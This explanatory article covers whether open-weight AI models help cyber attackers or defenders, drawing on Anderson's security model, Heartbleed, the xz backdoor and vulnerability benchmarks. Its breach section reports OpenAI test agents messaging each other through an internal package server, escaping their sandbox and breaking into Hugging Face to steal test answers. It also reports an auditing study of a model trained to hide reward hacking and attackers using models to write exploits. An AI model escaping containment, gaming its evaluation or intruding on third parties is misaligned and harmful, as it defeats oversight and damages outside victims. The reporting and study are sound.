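# Open AI models and cybersecurity: whether openness helps attackers or defenders, and whether safety warnings about it serve business interests

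## What open-weight models are and what the dispute is about

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Claude and GPT are closed models, which people can use only through an app or programming interface that the developer controls. During 2026, models of both kinds became good enough at reading code to find security flaws in widely used software and to write programs that exploit them. A dispute followed over whether companies should keep publishing the weights of such models. Some AI companies and security specialists say that publication gives attackers a tool nobody can take back. Others reply that defenders need the same tool, and that many of the warnings come from companies that sell closed models.

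### What a download contains, and what it allows

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training process repeatedly adjusts the weights, first using a huge body of text and later using tasks with scorable answers, until the program's outputs become useful. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters in a 1.51-terabyte file, or about two bytes per number. According to All Things Open, a site about open-source software, an ordinary program's source code gives explicit instructions, while training data shape a model through patterns. Anyone who opens the file can therefore see every number without knowing what any of them is for.

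A customer of a closed model never holds that file. Each request goes to the developer's servers, where the developer can read it, refuse it, log it or close the account. These measures, together with the refusals that developers train into the model, are its safeguards. None of this supervision applies to a person who runs a downloaded copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, such a person can run the model on private machines so that sensitive data stay there, study it, pass on copies, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, but it can also remove the trained refusals.

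Publication is also permanent. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove copies people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Access to a closed model, by contrast, can end overnight. Andrew Ng's AI newsletter reported in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* that in June 2026 the US government barred non-citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and that the company suspended Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. Such an order would not stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

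Running an open-weight model yourself costs money. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3*, the successor to GLM-5.2, gives two commands that install a serving program and start the model. But Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, says the machine needs at least 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Many people therefore rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. Willison found nine such providers for GLM-5.2 on a single marketplace the day after its release. The host can monitor how these customers use the model, but they can switch hosts or buy the hardware to run it themselves, and the original developer can't prevent either.

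Some models are neither fully closed nor fully open. OpenAI, for instance, has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its interface without giving them the weights. Some companies release both open and closed models. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and Google publishes its Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed.

### Open-weight and open-source

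Newspapers, governments and developers often call all downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, applies the term to an AI system only if anyone may study, modify and share it, and use it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code that trained and runs the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release raw data that it cannot share. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, uses a simpler and stricter test that requires the weights, training data and code. OLMo and a few other research models pass this test. The lecture lists the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM families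 as open-weight.

A model can fail to qualify as open source because of what the developer withholds or what the licence forbids. GLM-5.2 falls short only because the material behind its weights is missing. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model as long as they keep the notice. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, falls short on both counts. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that a business selling access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds 20 million US dollars over twelve months. Moonshot's own materials accordingly call the model "open weight", but the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) calls it open source.

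This difference matters for security because someone who has only the weights can probe the finished model, but needs the training data and code to investigate where a behaviour came from and try to reproduce it.

### An attack and a defence, step by step

Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from a company that keeps its invoices on an internet-connected server. The attack begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. If no fix exists when someone finds or uses the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the software's maker has had zero days to repair it. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, which the criminal needs next. An exploit is working code or a specially built input that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running a command on someone else's machine.

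Attackers then have to get the exploit to the target. They prepare with reconnaissance, which means collecting information about an organisation's machines, software and weak points. Once inside, they usually control one unimportant computer with an ordinary user's rights, and have to spread from there by stealing passwords and using further flaws to gain more control. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview chained together several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Finally, the criminal copies the invoices or locks them with ransomware, malicious software that makes files unreadable until the victim pays.

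Real attacks do not always follow this order. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used two closed models to help break into at least 14 companies. That work began with the targets. Claude researched which services they exposed to the internet, looked for possible vulnerabilities in those services, wrote exploit code, checked that the access worked and collected data. Some attacks need no exploit. Uren's newsletter also reported that in June 2026 intruders used an old credential to enter Klue, a business-intelligence platform, and stole the tokens its customers had used to link it to other services. At least five security firms lost data from their Salesforce accounts that way. A model that is very good at finding software flaws would have been of little help in that break-in.

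This is why a claim that a model "can hack" should specify the stage of the attack. Testers measure separately how well a model finds flaws and how well it writes exploits, and they use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether it can carry out an attack from beginning to end. A model's scores can differ between stages. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matches leading closed models at finding flaws but trails them at exploiting those flaws.

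Defenders, like attackers, start by finding a flaw. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, among other things. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the code, who wrote a patch. After maintainers publish a patch, companies whose products contain the code have to ship it in a new version, and the owner of each machine has to install that version. This can take a long time for a component like FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, and in which the same model found a 16-year-old flaw.

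The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. It is dangerous because the published fix shows attackers where to look. Defenders try to keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready. For the many flaws that still had no fix in April 2026, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a short string that doesn't reveal them but lets the company prove later what it knew and when.

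Bengio and colleagues note that the ability to find vulnerabilities quickly helps both attackers and defenders, and they leave open which side gains more. The question is hard to settle partly because the two sides have different work to do after finding a flaw. An attacker can start on an exploit the same afternoon, but a defender's discovery protects nobody until other people have fixed the software and installed the update. A faster model shortens the search for flaws, but a hospital that updates its machines twice a year will still be slow to install the fix.

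### Three questions that people run together

"Open models are safer" can be a claim about the model itself. A bank that installs an open model may want to know whether someone planted a hidden behaviour in it during training, and whether the bank can check for this better than it could with a closed model. The relevant evidence is what outsiders have discovered by examining weights.

The claim that open models improve security can also mean that once a capable model is available to everyone, people will use it to fix more flaws in other software than they exploit. Whether that is true depends on who uses the models, how quickly patches arrive, and how much more attackers can do with the model than without it (their "uplift"). Whether the model itself can be inspected is a separate question. A model with no hidden behaviour could still be excellent at breaking into hospitals' systems, and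 engineers might use a model that nobody can inspect to fix thousands of flaws.

A company that warns about open models can profit from the warning even if it is true, and it can also be honestly mistaken. The same applies to a company that publishes weights and says there is little to fear. Proof of a commercial motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it is not evidence of how many machines attackers will break into.

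The release of GLM-5.3 shows how easily the questions in this dispute are confused with one another. Z.ai, which routinely publishes its models' weights, wrote that the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected, and it held the weights back while it worked on security. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter, says the episode lent credibility to both sides. Z.ai's admission is evidence about the danger to other people's software, and it is harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor because it concerns Z.ai's own product. But it has no bearing on whether a bank should trust GLM-5.3 itself.

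### The releases of 2026 and the main camps

Five events in seven months set the terms of the argument:

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- 16 June: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, three days after opening the model to subscribers.
- 27 July: Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3, which it had launched on 16 July.
- 28 August: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3, two weeks after announcing the model.
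- 5 November: TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports the publication of that model's weights.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release but gave it to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Giving only vetted defenders access to a capable model, or one with fewer refusals, is called trusted access. In October 2026 the company expanded the arrangement into a three-tier programme that security professionals can apply to join.

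The developers of open-weight models became more cautious over the same months. Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights, citing safety evaluation and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. So some companies that publish weights also worry about hacking.

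The dispute has several camps, and some people belong to more than one. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for registered organisations, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with comparable abilities three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai takes a middle course, publishing a model's weights after a period of testing with vetted security partners. Uren holds that nobody can contain the capability any longer and that governments should focus on hardening computer systems. He reads a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in the same way. Advocates of openness such as Lambert want capable open models to support research, long-term safety and a wider distribution of power. Others would judge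 each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Still others see the warnings chiefly as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are meant to govern.

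## Whether public scrutiny makes AI models safer, as it can software

Advocates of open-weight models often argue that public scrutiny makes models safer, just as publishing source code lets outsiders find and report flaws in software. Public scrutiny has a mixed record even in software, and the argument applies only partly to models, because nobody can read or repair weights the way programmers read and repair code.

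### Kerckhoffs, Raymond and two famous flaws

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One required that a cipher stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. An army can easily change a key, but if it relies on a secret design and the enemy learns it, the army has to devise and distribute a new system. Most civilian cryptography still follows this principle. Kerckhoffs asked only that designers not depend on secrecy. Publishing a bad cipher does not by itself improve it, though people sometimes quote his rule as a reason to publish everything.

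Eric Raymond made the stronger claim in the late 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He was trying to explain, in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, why Linux, an operating system that volunteers were writing in public, had so few bugs. He called the claim Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Users test a program in different ways and bring different skills to it, so a bug that baffles one person may be obvious to another. They hardly need to coordinate, so adding more of them keeps helping. Torvalds offered one correction, that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and he thought finding it was the bigger challenge.

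Raymond was writing mainly about bugs that users run into. A security flaw may never show up in normal use, so someone has to look for it.

For two years nobody found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections for many of the world's web servers. At the end of 2011 the project added a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message with its stated length, and the second sends the message back. The new code didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. The flawed version came out on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently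 twelve days later. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable.

Heartbleed was a missing length check, a simple bug in code that anyone could read. According to Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, a German graduate student wrote the code as an unpaid volunteer, a British consultant approved it, and none of the thousands of large companies that used OpenSSL reviewed it afterwards. OpenSSL was receiving about 2,000 US dollars a year in donations. In April 2014, the Linux Foundation set up a fund for neglected projects, which agreed to pay two full-time OpenSSL developers.

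An attacker deliberately planted a flaw in xz, a compression library used across Linux systems, whereas Heartbleed was an accident. Most of the preparation took place in public. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless patch sent in October 2021 by someone using the name Jia Tan. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, pressed the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, to work faster or hand over control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and on 24 February 2024 released a version containing a backdoor. On several major Linux distributions, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

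Andres Freund, a developer but not a security researcher, discovered the backdoor on 28 March, just under five weeks after the release and before most distributions had added the new version to their stable editions. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund reports noticing that logins used too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it, and Freund traced the delay to the backdoor. Reading the public repository would not have been enough to find it, because one piece was only in the packaged release files and the rest was disguised among binary test data. Outside scrutiny caught the attack, but open access to the project had helped the attacker as well as Freund.

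### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

If anyone can read a program's code, defenders and attackers can both search it for flaws. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that, under reasonable assumptions, openness helps both equally.

The argument starts from how testing works. Testers find the most frequent bugs first. After a thousand hours, the bugs that remain are mostly rare enough to have escaped for a thousand hours, which is why reliability improves slowly. Anderson's follow-up chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), sketches the mathematics. Suppose a bug causes failures at a rate ε. It survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−εt). In a large program the number of bugs with rates near ε comes out at roughly K/ε, so rare bugs greatly outnumber common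 ones. Adding up the failure rates of all the surviving bugs gives

∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t

where K stands for the initial quality of the code and a lower K means better code.

Secrecy changes the rate at which an attacker finds security failures only if one side can see more than the other. If a program with K = 1 has public source code and its makers have tested it for t = 1,000 hours, an attacker will hit security failures at a rate of K/t, or 0.001 an hour. If the source is instead secret, and this makes every bug ten times harder to find, a factor Anderson calls λ, the same testing achieves only what 100 hours would have achieved with the source. Someone with the source would then hit the remaining flaws at a rate of λK/t, or 0.01 an hour. But the attacker lacks the source too and works at a tenth of the speed, which brings the rate back to 0.001. Anderson cancels the two factors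 of λ in the same way.

| Who can read the source | Failures per hour of attack |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 0.001 |
| Neither | 0.001 |
| Testers only | 0.0001 |
| Attackers only (for example, after a theft) | 0.01 |

Anderson expects the apparent advantage of closed code in the "testers only" row to fade after release. A company may have a few dozen employees testing with the source, but tens of thousands of people then test the product without it, and their combined work soon outweighs the employees'.

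The result depends on there being many independent bugs, on testers finding them at random, and on someone fixing each one as soon as it is found. Anderson offered the theorem mainly as a way to see which departures from these conditions matter.

Several of them favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, and users of a shared project may take more trouble to report problems. Companies often keep quiet about flaws until publicity forces them to act. Anderson's team once warned a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the company spent that time arguing over which department was to blame. When Anderson wrote the chapter, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so under the simple model it should have been that much more reliable. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, so better code or better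 testing must have compensated for Linux's smaller number of users.

Other departures favour closed code. When someone publishes a new type of attack, others can quickly check whether it works on open code. Published source also shows attackers which code is new, where most bugs are. Companies can assign paid staff to dull work, while volunteers mostly fix whatever annoys them. Anderson's example was the Linux driver for smartcards, which a hostile government might study much harder than any volunteer would. OpenSSL and xz were neglected in the same way.

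Some departures help attackers whether the code is open or not. Anderson imagines an extreme case in which a program has a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 of the million bugs, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the one the attacker uses is roughly 0.1%.

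The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL fits the idea that openness helps both sides about equally. Attackers could read the code for as long as defenders could, yet Durumeric and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before its disclosure. They checked network traffic recorded at four sites, so they couldn't rule out a careful attack elsewhere. Attempts to exploit the flaw began less than a day after the disclosure and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

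### Where weights differ from source code

A programmer could find where OpenSSL's code lacked a length check and add one, but the 753 billion numbers, or weights, that make up GLM-5.2 have no equivalent line to find and fix. Published weights are more like a compiled program than its source code. The equivalent of source code is the training data and training code, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. In the xz attack, the package people installed differed from the public code that others examined, and with most open-weight models outsiders get only the equivalent of the package.

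Having a model's weights still helps with safety testing. Most testing means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, which a closed model's customers can also do until the developer blocks them. People with the weights can run as many tests as their hardware allows, record the activity inside the model, see what happens when they change parts of it, or fine-tune it to find out how easily it goes wrong. In Anderson's terms, publishing the weights lowers λ for everyone, though nobody has measured by how much. It would lower λ a lot if researchers had reliable ways to interpret what they record. Their methods are improving, but Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that production systems had so far made little use of them.

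A bigger problem for the analogy is that models are harder to repair than software. Anderson's failure rate falls over time only because people remove the bugs they find. If a developer publishes weights and outsiders find a serious flaw, every copy already downloaded still has it, and attackers can learn how to use it from the published finding. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies that have built the model into their own products inherit the flaw. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Almost two months after Heartbleed was disclosed, 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable, but their operators had a small, exact patch available. Raymond expected the fix to be obvious to someone once enough people had looked, but a flaw in a model's weights rarely has an obvious fix. Repairing a model usually means more training, which may alter its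 behaviour elsewhere, and then everyone has to replace the whole file.

A developer can change a closed model for all its customers at once. This is an advantage if the developer hears about the flaw and chooses to act, but Anderson's experience with silent vendors is a reason not to assume that will happen. Outsiders also have a hard time checking whether the developer has fixed a problem or just made it harder to trigger.

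The analogy with software fails when an attacker uses the model as a tool. Anderson's testers and attackers look for flaws in the same program. But if an intruder uses GLM-5.3 to search a hospital's software for flaws, public scrutiny of the model's weights does nothing to fix that software.

Anderson's arithmetic can still be applied to this case, with the hospital's software as the program under test. Suppose a new model makes every bug ten times easier to find and both sides get it on the same day. The failure rate of software that has had 1,000 hours of testing rises from 0.001 to 0.01 an hour, because the attackers have sped up and no more bugs have been removed yet. If the defenders use the model too, each hour of their testing is worth ten of the old ones. After 900 hours they have the equivalent of 10,000 hours in total, and the rate is back to 0.001. In the long run, equal access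 leaves the defenders no worse off, but there is a dangerous period first, and the calculation assumes that they install every fix immediately, which few hospitals come close to doing.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should be secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. It applies to AI better than Linus's Law, which holds that bugs are easy to find and fix when enough people examine the code. A hospital that is safe only as long as attackers lack a good model doesn't meet Kerckhoffs's standard, because its safety depends on someone else keeping such models secret.

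### What access to weights has revealed

Public scrutiny is most useful when the concern is the model itself, such as a bank's fear that a model contains a hidden backdoor. A backdoor may activate only in response to a particular word or situation, so ordinary testing could miss it unless the testers happen to include that trigger.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems used to train chatbots, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who did not know this, to investigate the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all uncovered the hidden objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke the behaviour, and used a technique that separates a model's internal activity into patterns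 people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed to find the objective.

The result is encouraging for people who want more access, but the experiment involved only one model and four teams. The successful teams also had training data, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone. If the data made the difference, the result supports open source in the strict sense more than open weights. Anthropic also gave the teams access without publishing anything.

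Outsiders can look for flaws in open-weight models without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues conclude that having more researchers makes discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The same was true of Heartbleed. What people learn from an open model can also apply to closed models with a similar design. Attackers may therefore use an open model to find weaknesses in a closed one, because the closed model's developer would notice them testing it directly on its servers. Defensive researchers can learn from open models in the same way.

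Open weights also make safety tests repeatable, because a downloaded file stays the same. The developer of a closed model can alter or withdraw it, after which no outsider can check an earlier result. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026 and described the tests behind its decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). These included harmful prompts in 17 languages, each paired with a harmless one that resembled it, and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the worst the models could do. The company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Anyone who doubts that can download Inkling and fine-tune it themselves, but they could fine-tune a closed model only if its developer allowed it.

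For the public, the most useful testing happens before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous hacking, chemical and biological abilities, and another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. A company that never publishes weights could arrange the same tests. Publishing them also lets researchers the developer did not choose test the model, but only after it is too late to stop the release.

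Thinking Machines also argues that open weights make a developer's training choices "inspectable and revisable". The choices are revisable, but they are harder to inspect, because the weights result from those choices and contain no record of them.

### Hugging Face's case for openness

Hugging Face runs the best-known site for publishing and downloading open models, so it has a stake in the dispute. It responded to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview two weeks later with *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The essay argues that openness gives defenders a structural advantage. Its "openness" covers code, tools and working practices as well as models, so some of its points would hold even if every capable model were closed.

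| Hugging Face's point | What has to be open | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's results come from a whole system of computing power, data, tools, speed and autonomy, so smaller models inside expert-built systems might do as well for less money. | Nothing in particular | Someone could build such a system around an open or a closed model. |
| Open projects spread detection, verification, coordination and patching across a community, while a single vendor is a single point of failure. | Source code and disclosure | The point concerns the software that needs fixing. |
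| Secret code protects less than it used to, because AI helps people reverse-engineer compiled programs. | Nothing in particular | Closed models can do this too. |
| Companies that reward sheer output from AI coding tools put more flaws into private code that only they can fix. | Source code | Outsiders could fix the flaws if they could see the code. |
| Open models and tools give defenders the same class of abilities as attackers. | Weights, in part | Vetted defenders can get closed models through trusted access, but others can't. |
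| AI agents should take only approved types of action, and people need readable logs to supervise them. | Tools | An open control program can log and limit a closed model. |
| Defenders can connect agents to existing open-source scanners and intrusion detectors. | Tools | These tools work with any capable model. |
| Organisations with sensitive data can inspect and adapt a system and run it behind their own firewalls. | Weights and tools | Keeping both the data and the model on their own machines requires a copy of the weights. |
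| Security teams should share reviews, threat models and vulnerability databases. | Disclosure | No model needs to change hands. |

The essay's point about reverse engineering is one of its strongest, and it fits Anderson's model. If AI can work out what a compiled program does, keeping source code secret no longer makes bugs much harder to find, and λ moves towards 1. A vendor's ability and willingness to fix flaws then matter more than whether outsiders can read its code. Old, unmaintained firmware is especially at risk, as Hugging Face notes, because attackers can increasingly read it and no vendor is left to repair it. This is a good reason to open the source code of such programs, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should publish the weights of a model that is good at attacking them.

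The argument about single points of failure is weaker than it looks. Thousands of companies could have fixed OpenSSL, but none of them checked the new code, and xz depended on one tired volunteer. Hugging Face partly allows for this by saying that openness is especially powerful in communities with dedicated security professionals, and it gives the Linux kernel's security team as an example. Most small projects have no such team. A model that reviews code cheaply might do some of the checking they lack, but somebody still has to run it, verify what it finds and write the patches.

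The essay calls smaller models inside well-built systems particularly promising for defence, but it doesn't explain why attackers, who can also build good tools around a small model, would benefit less. It gives general reasons but no measurements, so it cannot show how large any of these advantages is.

Human supervision of AI agents also depends less on access to model weights than the essay's broad use of "open" suggests. A security team needs to see which files an agent read, which commands it ran and which steps a person approved. An open control program can record all of that, whichever model it calls. Even with published weights, the team could not learn why the model proposed a particular command, at least with the interpretability methods now in common use.

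The two remaining benefits do require open weights. Defenders can get a capable model without being vetted by a company, and organisations can run and adapt one without sending their data to anyone. Neither benefit depends on outsiders examining the weights.

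## What defenders gain from models they can run themselves

Less than three months after publishing its essay on openness, Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in to its systems. The commercial models it tried first would not analyse the evidence, so it used a capable open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose software turned out to be responsible for the break-in, have both published accounts, so the open-weight model's part in the defence is unusually well documented.

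### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

The intruders were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the test without the filters on its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions without waiting for a person. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct connection to the internet. They could fetch software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran internally.

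According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents started using Artifactory to leave one another messages in May, two months before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took the damaged installation offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used, told JFrog about it, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents got onto the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

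The agents, not OpenAI, chose Hugging Face as a target, because they inferred that the site might store the answers to the test. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public, along with flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, and copied four private code repositories. They also took private benchmark files, one of them from a user's account. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents took 17,600 actions in total, most of which failed.

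Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It already used a language model to sort important security alerts from routine ones, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to correlating several of these alerts. Its staff closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They also had to work out what the intruder had done, and their record of its actions contained more than 17,000 events.

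They wanted language models to read this log, and first tried leading commercial ones. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but Forlini found in its longer report of 27 July that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. The model helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

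When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a new alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. By then, OpenAI's monitoring had been detecting parts of the agents' behaviour for more than three weeks.

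GLM-5.2 made the log readable, but the staff could not determine from its analysis which machines were safe to keep. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed, explained why for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The agents had scattered test code that looked just like real malicious software, so the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

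### What a local copy changes

Safeguards on a closed model depend mainly on what a request contains, because it is hard to check who sent it. Someone investigating a break-in may send pages of attack code and ask what it does, and an attacker trying to debug that code could send the same pages. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the investigator too. Hugging Face complained that this had restricted only the defender, since its attacker was under no usage policy. The attacker was even less restricted than the company knew, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test.

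A local copy of GLM-5.2 runs without a provider's filter, and if the model itself refuses a request, the user can fine-tune it or try another model without anyone's permission.

Hugging Face also gained privacy. The log contained working credentials, and sending it to a commercial provider would have put another copy of them on someone else's servers during the break-in. Companies that search their own software for flaws face a similar choice, because the model has to read the code. Kai's *An open security harness that runs on your own models* (2026) offers a bug-finding tool built for customers who will not send their source code to anyone. A company loses this privacy if it rents GLM-5.2 from a hosting firm instead of running the model itself.

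A local copy also keeps working when a supplier cuts off access. Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas, three engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, write in *Build your own vulnerability harness* that developers who built closely around one model have already seen it become unavailable. A recent example is the June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5, which *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) called an effective ban. Jones and colleagues recommend designing security tools so that the model inside can be swapped. That also protects a company that uses only closed models, as long as its suppliers don't all cut it off at once.

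Fine-tuning a model on an organization's private code could help it find flaws that break the organization's own coding conventions. Suppose every page of a hospital's booking system is meant to call the same function to check who is logged in. A general model may miss a page that leaves out the call, but a model trained on the hospital's code might catch it, because the call appears hundreds of times in that code. Kai supports this use but gives no figures showing that such a model finds more flaws. Some closed models can also be fine-tuned, but the customer has to upload the code.

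Estimates of the money saved vary widely. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the code-scanning company Semgrep put its price at about a sixth of that of comparable closed models. Neither figure measures how much useful work a defender gets for the money.

### Tests of open models at finding flaws

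Semgrep has tested that directly, on a type of flaw that lets one user of a website see another's data. For example, a site might show any customer record whose number appears in the web address, without checking whether the record belongs to the person asking. These flaws are common but hard to detect automatically, because the problem is a missing check rather than dangerous code.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes the first comparison, in June. The company took real open-source applications in which it already knew of such flaws, and gave each model the same instructions. It scored the answers on precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, and recall, the share of the real flaws that the model found. The two combine into a single score, F1:

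F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

A model that reports everything as a flaw has perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 score is low. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20%. Four other open-weight models scored between 17% and 23%, so GLM-5.2 was an exception. Semgrep warned that the results came from one run of one task on one dataset.

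The warning was justified. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports an August run of the benchmark in which GLM-5.2 scored only 26.8%. Newer closed models had also moved well ahead. Some of the results were:

| Model | Weights | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per real flaw (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 74.1% | 58.8% | 65.6% | 0.44 |
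| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 78.8% | 34.5% | 48.0% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 76.3% | 24.4% | 36.9% | 0.33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% | 0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open two weeks later | 81.6% | 13.9% | 23.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 88.9% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 0.02 |

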